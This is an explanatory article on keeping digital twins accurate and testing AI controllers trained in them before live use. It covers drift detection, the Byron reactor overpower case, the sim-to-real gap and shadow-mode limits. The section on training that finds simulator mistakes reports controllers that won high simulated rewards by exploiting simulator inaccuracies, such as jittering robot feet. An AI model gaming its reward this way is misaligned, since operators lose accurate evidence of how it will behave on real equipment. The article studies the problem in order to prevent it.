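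According to the National Academies, engineers have mature methods for assessing some models of a single component or one kind of physics, but methods are less developed for models fitted to data and for systems that combine many components. A twin used to train an AI controller for a large plant may well be fitted to data and combine many components. The National Academies committee calls deciding whether a twin is fit for its purpose an unsolved mathematical problem in complex cases.

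People who gave evidence to the committee felt that there was more publicity about digital twins than evidence of their success. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Engineering* (2023), Charles Farrar of Los Alamos National Laboratory said that validation data are often difficult and costly to obtain, and that engineers struggle to reproduce the loads that structures face in real use. Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan added that models often cannot handle rare events. The tank's operators can create a rare event with a two-hour test fill, but grid operators cannot black out a region to test a model, so they have to rely on small test signals and recordings of unplanned disturbances.

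## How is a digital twin kept accurate while the plant changes?

A validation test compares the twin with the plant as it is on the day of the test. Afterward, equipment wears out, technicians repair it and managers change how they run it, while the twin's equations stay the same. The table shows how a tank's behavior could drift from the predictions of a twin that had passed its tests.

| Change | Example in the tank | Result |
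|---|---|---|
| Wear | The pump's maximum flow falls from 0.30 to 0.27 m³/s | The twin predicts 0.43 m too much after two hours at full power |
| Repair | A technician mounts the new pressure sensor 5 cm lower than the old one | Every reading is 5 cm too high |
| New equipment | A new pipe draws 0.02 m³/s without passing the outlet meter | The predicted level gains a further 14 cm of error each hour |
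| Operating practice | A new AI controller fills the tank hard every night | A small error in the floor area starts to matter |
| Delayed data | Readings begin to arrive five minutes late | During a full-power fill, the twin starts up to 18 cm too low |

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) use "concept drift" to mean a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and its output. The new pipe causes concept drift because the same metered flows now lead to a lower level. Nightly hard fills change only the inputs, so they are not concept drift.

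### Continuous validation

Continuous validation repeats the comparison between twin and plant during normal operation. For the tank, it could work like this:

1. Take a window of recent records, such as the last two hours.
2. Run the twin over that window with the recorded flows, starting from the recorded level and making no corrections along the way.
3. Subtract the predicted level from the measured one, and divide this residual by the standard deviation that instrument errors alone would cause.
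4. If the result is beyond a threshold, such as 3, find out whether the sensor, the twin or the plant has changed.
5. Repair the sensor, recalibrate the twin, or withdraw the twin until someone finds the cause.
6. Before a recalibrated twin returns to service, test it on records that played no part in the recalibration.

If the tank's floor area is 450 m² instead of the 500 m² set in the twin, the residual takes about 50 minutes of rapid filling to pass a threshold of 3. A shorter window would miss the error, and a much longer one would delay the alarm.

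### A trial on a model crane

In *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, Mertens and Denil (2025) tested a way to keep a twin accurate on a laboratory gantry crane about 70 cm across, a miniature of the cranes that unload container ships. The twin plans each sideways move so that the container arrives with little swing. Each move also serves as a validation experiment, in which software compares the measured position, speed and swing angle with simulated ones, using five measures of error. If a measure exceeds its threshold, the software estimates new parameters for the twin. If no parameters restore the match, the crane has changed in a way the twin's equations cannot describe, and engineers have to find new ones because the procedure does not automate that step.

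To imitate worn bearings, Mertens and Denil first tightened the screws on the crane's cart, but they could not reliably return the screws to their original setting. Instead, they raised the twin's top speed, normally 0.281 m/s, by 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, and ran ten moves at each speed. The table shows the smallest mismatch that each measure detected.

| Measure of error | Position | Speed | Swing angle |
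|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | Not reliable |
| Root mean square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean normalized distance | 10% | 10% | About 20% |
| Maximum relative error | Not reliable | Large mismatches only | Large mismatches only |
| Total normalized distance | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |

All five measures had worked in an earlier simulation-only test in which the twin had the wrong rope length, but that test poorly predicted how they would perform on the real crane. Mertens and Denil suspect that raising the top speed also changed the planned path, so thresholds based on the old path were no longer suitable.

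Recalibration worked only with a good first guess. The crane's actual top speed averaged 0.282 m/s. When the software started its search from the twin's value, which was too high, its estimates averaged 0.294 m/s, about 4% too high, and varied widely. When it started from 90% of the twin's value, they averaged 0.279 m/s, about 1% too low. In this case an engineer could have read the top speed off the recording.

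The thresholds would probably cause many false alarms in daily use. Each was the largest value in ten normal moves, so the next normal move has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it. A crane that makes 100 moves a day would average about nine false alarms a day from each measure. Engineers could set better thresholds with more normal moves, but those thresholds would miss smaller changes.

### Delays and false alarms on testbed recordings

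In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) tested how well a detector works when the twin has poor data. They trained a twin on normal recordings from the SWaT and HAI testbeds, and their detector added up unusual prediction errors over time. They then delayed the twin's input data by ten time steps without retuning the detector.

| Testbed | Twin's data | Attacks detected | Average delay | False alarm rate |
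|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | On time | 35 of 35 | 22 steps | 1.38% |
| SWaT | Late | 35 of 35 | 26 steps | 1.65% |
| HAI | On time | 48 of 50 | 28 steps | 0.48% |
| HAI | Late | 49 of 50 | 44 steps | 1.67% |

The harm from late data is easy to miss because the detector limits how often it can start an alarm. Each alarm lasts 10 steps, and the detector then waits 50 steps before it can start another, so it can start an alarm on at most one in every 60 steps, or 1.67%. If the false alarm rate counts new alarms per time step, as its definition suggests, the detector with late data was sounding about as often as it could during normal operation. An alarm set to start every 60 steps, regardless of the data, would also detect every long attack, after an average of 30 steps.

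The HAI result with timely data is much better evidence, because false alarms began only about once every 210 steps, though that is still 17 an hour at one step per second. Kampourakis and colleagues used attacks and late data in the study and left changes in the plant's own behavior to later work.

### Sensor, twin or plant?

An alarm does not identify its cause, but the way the residual develops helps to narrow it down.

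| Behavior of the tank's residual | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Grows steadily, whatever the pump does | Leak, unmetered pipe or drifting level sensor |
| Grows as the tank fills and shrinks as it drains | Wrong floor area, or a level sensor that registers only part of each change |
| Grows only while the pump runs | Faulty inflow meter |
| Appears while the level is changing and vanishes when it is steady | Late readings |
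| Jumps once and stays | Sensor that someone has replaced or knocked |

Some causes still produce identical residuals, such as a sensor that drifts down by 1 mm an hour and a leak of 0.14 liters a second. A person can tell them apart by checking the water level with a measuring tape. If the tape agrees with the sensor, water has been lost.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, tried to automate this diagnosis on a simulated site with four wells and 15 instruments. The software raised a false alarm about once every 37 days. It detected 91% of sensor faults, with a median delay of 7.3 hours, and named the right cause for 74% of them. It detected every attack, with a median delay of 1.7 hours, but identified only 42% as attacks at the time of the alarm and 73% six hours later. Operators might therefore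 do well to put the plant in a safe condition before settling the cause.

The software had no category for a plant that had actually changed. The closest test applied a twin from one simulated site to another with different wells and a warmer climate. False alarms rose twentyfold, to about one every two days. Fitting the twin to the new site fixed this, but required 180 days of normal operating data, in 60 three-day records. A real plant may be harder still, since *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) found that detection rates from a simulated process did not carry over to a real plant.

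### How a twin follows a bad sensor

Between validation checks, software usually corrects the twin's estimate with each new reading. This is called data assimilation, and its simplest form is

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

A gain of 0 ignores the sensor, and a gain of 1 ignores the prediction. If all errors are random, the best choice is

gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance)

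where the variance is the square of the standard error. With a standard error of 2.8 cm for the tank's prediction and 2 cm for its sensor, the gain is about 0.67. A prediction of 4.18 m and a reading of 4.21 m then give 4.18 + 0.67 × 0.03 = 4.20 m.

A drifting sensor violates the assumption that errors are random. Suppose inflow equals outflow, both flow meters are perfect and the true level stays at 4.00 m, but the level sensor's reading falls 2 cm before each update. At the tenth update it reads 3.80 m.

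| Gain | Prediction | Residual | New estimate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 m | 0.20 m | 4.00 m | None |
| 0.1 | 3.93 m | 0.13 m | 3.92 m | 0.08 m |
| 0.67 | 3.83 m | 0.03 m | 3.81 m | 0.19 m |
| 1 | 3.82 m | 0.02 m | 3.80 m | 0.20 m |

At a gain of 0.67, the residual is 3 cm, which is less than its normal scatter of about 3.5 cm, so no alarm sounds even though the twin and the sensor both read about 20 cm too low.

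A lower gain makes the sensor's drift easier to see, but it also makes the twin depend more on the flow meters, which have their own errors. In the long run, a steady drift produces a residual equal to the drift per update divided by the gain. A sensor that drifts by 1 mm an hour drifts by 0.25 mm per update. If the tank's flow meters keep their usual errors, they shift the prediction by about 5 mm per update, and the resulting residual is also this shift divided by the gain. The flow meters' effect is therefore about 20 times as large as the sensor's at every gain, so tuning the gain cannot reveal a slow drift.

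Recalibration can spread a sensor's error into the twin's parameters. Suppose the tank's floor area is 500 m², but the level sensor now registers only 90% of each change. Software that fits the twin to the sensor will calculate the area as 556 m². If a fast two-hour fill starts from a correct reading of 3.90 m, the twin predicts a final level of 5.84 m and the sensor shows the same level, but water is running over the 6.0 m rim.

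### Three years above the limit at Byron

Two nuclear reactors at the Byron plant in Illinois exceeded their licensed power because of a similar loop, though it involved no AI and its model was a short calculation. Operators calculate a reactor's heat output from a heat balance, which depends mainly on the flow and temperature of the water entering the steam generators. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, plants also calibrate their neutron detectors to this calculation. Any error in the measured water flow therefore carries over to the detector readings.

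Byron measured the flow with venturis, narrowed sections of pipe where the pressure drop indicates the flow. A dirty venturi reads high, so operators run the reactor below its limit without knowing it. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International put such losses at 0.5% to 3% of output. To recover lost power, Byron's owner, Exelon, began correcting the venturis with ultrasonic meters in May 2000. The ultrasonic meters read low, which made the calculated power too low, so operators raised the reactors' output until the calculated power reached its target. *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded* (Exelon, 2004) gives worst-case levels of 102.62% and 101.88% of the licensed limit.

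Byron's electrical output differed from that of its sister plant, Braidwood, as soon as the meters were installed, an early sign of trouble recorded in Exelon's chronology, which Hills (2003) reproduced in *Public Meeting to Discuss Operation Above the Licensed Thermal Power Limits*. Several reviews found no fault with the meters. In February 2002, a review found anomalies in fuel consumption, and Exelon removed the corrections at Byron. It restored them after its fuel specialists found consumption within the predicted range.

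In August 2003, engineers compared an ultrasonic meter on the main pipe with the sum of the meters on its four branches. The results differed by 1.572%, more than the allowed 0.70%, and Exelon cut power. At first it trusted the meter on the main pipe and estimated that the first reactor had reached 101.6%. A test with a radioactive tracer later showed that this meter also read low and that the venturis, which Exelon had been correcting with the ultrasonic meters, were accurate.

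The NRC rated the problem's safety significance as very low, and Exelon's analyses found that the reactors would still have met their safety criteria. But the problem could have been widespread. The NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) counted 30 US reactors with the same type of meter.

### Ways to break the loop

Operators need some evidence that the twin's updates cannot influence. Each way of getting it has a price.

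| Method | Example in the tank | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a measurement | A second level sensor never corrects the twin | The measured level has an error of 2 cm, instead of 1.4 cm from averaging both sensors |
| Add an independent instrument | A radar sensor checks the pressure sensor | Purchase, wiring and maintenance |
| Inspect the plant | Someone measures the level by tape every week | Staff time, and a drift of 1 mm an hour can reach 17 cm between visits |
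| Limit the parameters | Software may change the floor area by at most 1% | An engineer has to approve any larger change, even a real one |

The held-back sensor can reveal a slow drift within a day. Averaging the difference between two sensors over a day's 96 readings reduces the random error to about 3 mm. A drift of 1 mm an hour would shift that average by 12 mm on the first day, which is enough to detect.

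An independent instrument should work on a different principle from the one it checks. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-41* (1996) describes a reactor that was running at 104% power while its neutron detectors showed 100% and its heat balance was also 4% too low. A monitor that measures radioactive nitrogen in the cooling water gave the correct figure. At Byron, by contrast, the check on the main pipe used another ultrasonic meter, which had the same fault.

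Limits on parameters need to be set carefully because they can also block valid corrections. At Byron, if Exelon had limited corrections to 1%, the excess power would have stayed at about 1%, but the same limit would have prevented a full correction of a venturi that really was 3% off.

Weather forecasters face this problem every day, because they correct satellite readings using an atmospheric model that has its own errors. Francis, Fowler and colleagues (2023), in *The role of anchor observations in disentangling observation and model bias corrections*, note that the basic theory of data assimilation assumes that neither the observations nor the model has a systematic error. Forecasters therefore keep some trusted "anchor" observations, such as weather balloon readings. In the European system that NWP SAF's *ECMWF VarBC* describes, a satellite correction incurs a penalty if it worsens the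 fit to these anchors. Without anchors, the system may correct observations to fit the model. ACTRIS, a European network for atmospheric research, warns that this makes the whole system converge on the model. For a plant, this would mean adjusting an accurate sensor until it agreed with an inaccurate twin.

### Returning a corrected twin to service

Recalibrating a twin can make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues warn that a large neural network may fit a short run of recent data too closely and lose accuracy in conditions where it used to predict well. Their method keeps the old model in use while it trains a new one, compares both on the same recent data, and switches only if the new model predicts better. In a simulated metal-printing process, the method improved control and reduced violations of the process's limits. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for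 Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement with a "live" and an "idle" model.

This comparison still depends on the sensors. If they have drifted, the model that follows the drift more closely will appear more accurate. A quiet week also provides no evidence about hard fills, and records of old hard fills may predate the change to the tank. The operators would need a new test fill, with a tape measurement at the end.

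### What to do with the AI controller

A divergence doesn't always call for action. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a ventilation controller with a drifting carbon dioxide sensor. At eight times the normal drift, 7% of its decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect information, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Such errors matter less in building ventilation than they would with a nearly full tank, so the threshold for withdrawing a twin should depend on how close the plant is to harm.

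Once the error could matter, the operators should transfer closed-loop control of the pump from the AI controller to a simple fallback, such as a float switch that keeps the tank level between 3 and 4 m. The electricity bill would rise, but the level would stay far from the rim while engineers looked for the cause. Having a person approve the AI controller's commands is a weaker remedy if that person sees only the twin's estimate and the reading from the sensor that the twin has been following.

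The next step depends on how the controller uses the twin. A controller that runs the twin live can resume work when the twin passes its tests again. But correcting the twin doesn't change the rule of a controller that learned in it. If that controller learned that a two-hour fill from 3.70 m is safe, it will keep ordering that fill even if the tank turns out to be smaller than the twin assumed. Engineers have to test the controller again in the corrected twin and retrain it if it fails. They should also stop any learning from live data until they know which readings were wrong.

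Other systems may depend on the same twin. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a defense that keeps changing a control system's configuration to confuse intruders and uses a twin to block changes that look unsafe. When the simulated plant drifted, the twin blocked more changes and the defense detected fewer attacks, although the plant still appeared safe. Operators who withdraw a twin therefore need a list of everything that uses it, including the alarms.

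## Does an AI controller that works in a digital twin work on the real system?

Some AI controllers trained in simulators also work on real systems. They have run a distillation column in Japan for more than four years and kept plasma in place in two experimental fusion machines. Others have earned high scores in simulation through behavior that was useless on real equipment. Engineers call the loss of performance from simulation to real equipment the sim-to-real gap.

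### Why performance drops

The most obvious cause is an error in the model, such as the wrong floor area that makes an unsafe two-hour fill look safe in the tank's twin.

The real system can also enter conditions that nobody simulated. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PJM, which operates the power grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC. Pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. If a controller had been trained only on simulations of ordinary springs, its training would not have included demand this low.

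A delay that the twin leaves out can cause trouble even when the twin is otherwise perfect. Suppose the tank is at 4.00 m, its target is 4.10 m, and every 15 minutes the controller orders enough water to close the gap between the latest reading and the target. In a twin without delays, the level reaches 4.10 m in one step and stays there. If readings from the real tank arrive one step late, the controller still receives a reading of 4.00 m after the level has reached 4.10 m, so it orders another 10 cm. The level rises to 4.20 m, falls back to 4.00 m, and repeats this cycle every 90 minutes for as long as the delay lasts.

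### Training that finds the simulator's mistakes

Training in a simulator searches for the controller that scores highest, whether the score comes from a real improvement or an error in the simulator. Suppose the tank's operators try 100 pumping plans in the twin. All 100 would really cost the same, but the twin's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $10 a day. The plan that looks cheapest will appear to save about $25 a day, though it actually saves nothing. With 100,000 plans, the false saving grows to about $44 a day. A longer search therefore tends to find larger errors as well as better plans.

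*The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a legged robot for reinforcement learning research, reports that in early experiments a controller earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet. It used bang-bang control, which means switching back and forth between extreme commands. The jittering earned high rewards because the simulator was inaccurate, and the robot's feet would not have behaved the same way on a real floor. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) similarly reports that one controller's bang-bang use of a vehicle's throttle and steering worked well in simulation but poorly on the real machine.

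A more accurate simulator doesn't necessarily produce a controller that works outside it. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking controllers inside neural networks that simulate a four-legged robot, then tested them in a separate physics model. Singh briefly retrained 18 copies of a published simulator on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original over one and eight steps, but 13 of them produced controllers that failed in the physics model. The physics model was also a simulation, built by Singh, so the result shows a gap between two simulators, not between a simulator and a real robot.

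Short tests were also misleading. Simulators that Singh trained to predict one step ahead did better at one step than those trained on longer runs, but their error after 100 steps, or two seconds, was 2.6 times as large. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) found that researchers working on data center cooling rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves. A vendor's accuracy figure for a model is therefore weak evidence about a controller trained on it.

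### What the remedies guarantee

Engineers can vary the simulator's parameters during training so that the controller has to handle many slightly different plants. For the tank, they might draw a new floor area between 400 and 550 m² for each simulated day. In the smallest tank, a two-hour hard fill raises the level by 2.70 m, so a controller that allows for this case would start such fills at 3.30 m or lower. In the real 450 m² tank, the level would then peak no higher than 5.70 m. The drawback is that the tank is often emptier than it needs to be.

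This protects only against the kinds of error the engineers thought to vary. If they left out sensor errors, a level sensor that reads 0.40 m too low would still cause an overflow. Reinforcement learning also usually maximizes the average score, so a controller may do badly on a few plants within the range.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, used this method for TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, which is a ring-shaped machine that holds very hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The team varied the plasma's pressure, resistivity and current profile over ranges based on past experiments, and added delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets to the simulator. They also stopped a training run whenever the plasma entered a state that they knew the simulator represented poorly. The controller learned to avoid those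 states, but this can't help with simulator errors that nobody has noticed.

Some engineers make the simulation harder than reality. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a pendulum controller trained in simulation against stronger disturbances than the real equipment usually faces. The controller then ran on the hardware without further tuning, though the tests lasted only about eight minutes in total.

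Another remedy is pessimism where the model is uncertain. Designers train several neural networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to the cooling of two large building complexes. For a quantity with an upper limit, their controller accepts a command only if

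average prediction + α × spread of the predictions ≤ limit

where a larger α means more caution. Suppose the tank's networks predict a level of 5.86 m with a spread of 0.03 m, and α is 2. The result is 5.92 m, so the controller allows the fill. But if all the networks learned from the twin with the wrong floor area, they share its error, and the water really reaches 6.10 m.

Pessimism therefore guarantees a safety margin only if the spread matches the size of the real errors. In Singh's tests, disagreement ranked predictions well from most to least reliable, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. However, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

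Engineers can also skip the simulator and train the controller on the plant's own records, a method called offline reinforcement learning. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose it because accurate simulators of server rooms are hard to build. This removes the simulator's errors, but the records cover only the commands the old controller gave. Luo and colleagues ran into this problem because their existing controller had kept many settings constant. Their first models predicted energy use well but gave the commands almost no weight, so they were useless for choosing a command.

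The team found the fault, which ordinary accuracy scores had missed, by changing one command at a time, such as raising a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5°F, and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They fixed most of it by cutting the sensor inputs from 176 to 50. They also trained only on data from days when the AI controller was running the cooling system, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

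Finally, a controller can correct a steady mismatch as it runs, by adding up past errors and pushing harder the longer an error lasts. This is called integral action, the "I" in PID, the most common type of industrial controller. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, added it to a learned controller and tested the result on a simulation of a plasma that was not used in training. A time-weighted measure of tracking error fell by 78%. But integral action relies on the sensor, so if the tank's level sensor reads 0.20 m too low, the controller will steadily push the real level 0.20 m too high.

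### Results on real equipment

The largest body of evidence comes from cooling, chemical processing and fusion research. The figures for the distillation column come from a conference talk by its owner, ENEOS Materials, which Control Global reported in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the coverage.

| Equipment | Time under AI control | Reported result | Compared with | Who reported it |
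|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plants at a university and a mixed-use complex | Alternate days for three months each | 9% and 13% less energy | Existing controller on the other days | Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the controls supplier Trane |
| Two server rooms in China | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | 14% to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy | PID control at similar server loads | Zhan and colleagues, with funding and co-authors from an industry partner |
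| Distillation column in Japan | 35 days in early 2022, then routine use | About 40% less steam | Manual control, with no stated comparison period | The plant's owner, in vendor-sponsored coverage |
| TCV tokamak | Up to about a second per experiment | Average shape error of 0.75 cm in a basic test | A goal of 2 cm | Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center |
| EXL-50U tokamak in China | Part of each of more than ten plasma runs | Typical position error of 1 to 5 mm, with less coil effort | PID control on other runs | Xing and colleagues, mostly from ENN, which develops the machine |

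#### Buildings and data centers

Luo and colleagues' trial has the best design of the five. The team alternated the controllers daily, which gave both similar weather, and dropped the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects were not attributed to the other. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Engineers had also tuned the existing controller beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline for the AI.

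The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had fewer choices. A mistake could also matter most in these conditions. The AI kept temperatures and flows within their limits about as often as the old controller, so both sometimes exceeded them. That was acceptable for comfort in a building but would not be for the pressure in a gas pipeline.

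*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's better-known data center cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that claim lacks a public primary source. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their algorithm as similar to Google's.

In China, the data center's operator let Zhan and colleagues' AI control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. The rooms stayed within their temperature limits throughout. The most convincing comparison was between 14 days under AI control and the next 14 days under PID control, in the summer of 2024. The AI used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

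The headline range is less certain. The 21% figure compares a single day in November with a few hours in May. The measure also counts only the electricity used by the air-cooling units, not the chillers. The AI tended to slow the units' fans and open their chilled-water valves slightly wider, which may have shifted some of the cooling work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues expect this effect to be small, and metering the whole cooling system would show whether they are right.

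#### A chemical plant

The ENEOS column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. In a test that Yokogawa (2022) announced as a world first, the AI ran the column for 35 days without operators taking over or any batch falling below standard. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that, after almost a year of testing, ENEOS would officially adopt the system.

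The 40% steam saving is hard to interpret because it compares the AI with people turning valves by hand. A better conventional controller might have achieved part of it, though ENEOS chose this column because conventional control had not fully solved the problem. The system's long service is stronger evidence. According to ENEOS, it has worked through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, daily changes in the raw material and regular shutdowns without problems in the model. Yokogawa has since moved to a larger process with the group of agents at the Fadhili gas plant, but the results there are still early.

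#### Fusion experiments

The plasma in a tokamak is more efficient when magnetic fields stretch it vertically, but stretching also makes any small movement up or down grow exponentially. In the 2022 TCV experiments, a conventional controller started the plasma and then handed over to a single neural network, which set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network worked on the real tokamak without retuning after simulation, but this depended on a simulator built on decades of plasma physics.

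In newer work at EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 to match one recorded plasma run and by 2.3 to match another, and add realistic noise. Without these changes, the simulation of one run tended to lose control of the plasma, which had stayed bounded in the real run. On the machine, the AI took over only for a short window, such as 0.2 seconds, and the usual control system handled the rest.

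A research tokamak can also tolerate failures that a public utility cannot. In one series of 251 runs at EXL-50U before these tests, 95 ended by suddenly losing the plasma. Larger machines will be less able to tolerate such losses, which can damage their structure. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a controller for a machine the size of ITER, the large international reactor, only in simulation. When the researchers changed how the plasma carried and absorbed heat, the controller still met both of its targets at some operating points but not others.

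#### Power grids

PJM has been more cautious. During a violent windstorm in 2022, it had to order another company to disconnect customers while 16 transmission lines or other pieces of equipment were out of service. Its staff later developed a method that calculates how much demand to cut and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report that an operator would still have to check each plan before PJM sent it out.

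That caution is reasonable, because a grid operator cannot test controllers the way the cooling trials did. A building needs cooling every day, so engineers can switch controllers each night and compare them fairly within three months. Grid emergencies that require disconnecting customers may be years apart, and no two are alike.

### From simulation to closed-loop control

CISA advises operators to start with quick, simple tests, move to more realistic ones that include hardware in the loop, and only then test in production. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled data centers, proposes a similar sequence that includes a period in shadow mode. The table applies these stages to the tank.

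| Stage | How it works | Evidence it adds | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The AI controls the twin | Behavior in thousands of situations, including dangerous ones | The AI overfills the tank when demand suddenly stops |
| Hardware in the loop | The AI sends commands to a real PLC, which runs a simulated pump | Timing, units and recovery from lost signals | The PLC reads liters per second where the AI meant cubic meters |
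| Shadow mode | The AI receives live data, but software only records its commands | Commands in response to real noise, faults and demand | The AI reacts wildly to a spike from the level sensor |
| Advice | Operators enter the commands they accept | The plant's response to those commands, and operators' reasons for rejecting others | The real pump takes longer to speed up than the simulated one |
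| Bounded closed-loop control | The AI sends commands directly, within fixed limits | The plant's response to a long series of the AI's own commands | The level swings because readings arrive late |

ENEOS followed much of this route. Its engineers trained the AI in a simulator built from plant data, reviewed its behavior, and trained it further if they could not explain an action or see its energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the accepted settings into the control system themselves. The AI got direct control only after those six months, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns still active.

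During the advice stage, operators reject the commands that look wrong to them, so those commands never reach the plant. If operators accept 95% of the recommendations, the results provide little evidence of what the other 5% would have done in closed-loop control.

### What 90 days in shadow mode can prove

Shadow mode is attractive because it uses real data and puts nothing at risk. Suppose the tank's AI runs in shadow mode for 90 days and makes one decision every 15 minutes, which is 96 a day and 8,640 in total. Engineers review them all and find none unsafe.

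If each decision independently has a probability *p* of being unsafe, the chance of seeing no unsafe decisions in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the AI makes no unsafe decisions among 8,640 in shadow mode, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe decisions is about 3/8,640, or one in 2,880. The AI makes 35,040 decisions a year, so it could still make about 12 unsafe ones a year.

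Making decisions more often would not lower the yearly bound. With one decision a minute, the bound per decision would be 15 times lower, but the AI would make 15 times as many decisions, so the yearly bound would still be about 12 unsafe decisions. Only a longer period without an unsafe decision would lower it, and getting it down to one a year would take three years.

The bound is also optimistic because it assumes that decisions are independent. Two decisions 15 minutes apart usually involve almost the same level, demand and electricity price, so the second adds little information. If each day counts as only one independent test, the bound is about 12 unsafe days a year, each of which could contain many unsafe decisions. A test from March to May provides no evidence about how the controller would handle demand during an August heat wave.

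An even larger problem is that the plant never responds to the AI's commands in shadow mode. Suppose the existing controller holds the tank at 4.00 m while the town draws 0.10 m³/s, and the AI orders the full 0.30 m³/s every time. Each order looks safe to the reviewers because it would raise the level by only 0.36 m in 15 minutes. But the pump doesn't carry out the order, so the level stays at 4.00 m and the AI gives the same order again. In closed-loop control, six such orders in a row would raise the level by 2.16 m and overflow the tank. The AI might reduce the flow as the water rose, but the records cannot show whether it would, because the level was never high in shadow mode.

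To judge a recorded command, reviewers therefore have to predict what it would have done, usually by simulating it in the twin. If the twin has the wrong floor area, this check may pass the same bad commands that the AI learned from the twin. Estimates based on plant records have narrower uses. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) used records from the Frontier supercomputer to estimate the savings from different cooling settings, but considered only small changes within the range of conditions in the model's training data.

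Evidence about the plant's response has to come from real commands, and it also builds up slowly. ENEOS' 35-day run covered about 3,360 decisions, one every 15 minutes. If none was unsafe, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 31 unsafe decisions a year. Four years with no unsafe decisions would lower the bound to less than one a year, as long as the column and its AI stayed much the same. ENEOS has reported no problems with the model over that time, but it has not published how often the AI reached its limits or how often operators switched it off.

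## How are simulations kept apart from live control?

Testing an AI controller often places simulated and real equipment side by side. Hardware-in-the-loop tests use a real PLC, and shadow mode uses live readings. The table shows what could pass between the simulation and live control at the tank.

| Failure | Example in the tank | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| A test command reaches the plant | An engineer tests an order for 0.30 m³/s, and the real pump carries it out | Separate network zones, addresses and credentials |
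| Simulated data reach live control | A simulated level of 2.0 m replaces the real level of 5.5 m, and the controller orders more water | Separate test equipment, and labels that show where data come from |
| An intruder gets in through the twin | Someone takes over the twin's server and uses its connection to reach the PLC | One-way gateways, and no standing access to the control network |

### Test commands that reach real equipment

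Copying the live system is the quickest way to build a test system, but the copy contains the real PLC's address and password, so the first test command may start the real pump. An engineer who changes the address in one settings file may not know that a second file also contains it.

Network zones guard against such slips. Operators put the test computers in one zone and the PLCs in another, then block all traffic between zones except what they expressly allow. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, treats fixed lists of permitted addresses and services as the minimum protection between zones. It also describes a finer division, in which a sensor may communicate only with its own controller. At the tank, the PLC would accept traffic only from the SCADA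 server, and the test computers would have no route to either.

Separate credentials add another barrier. If the test system's key does not work on the live plant, a test command sent there by mistake fails. A PLC that uses basic Modbus accepts commands from any device that can reach it, so operators would need a gateway in front of it to check credentials.

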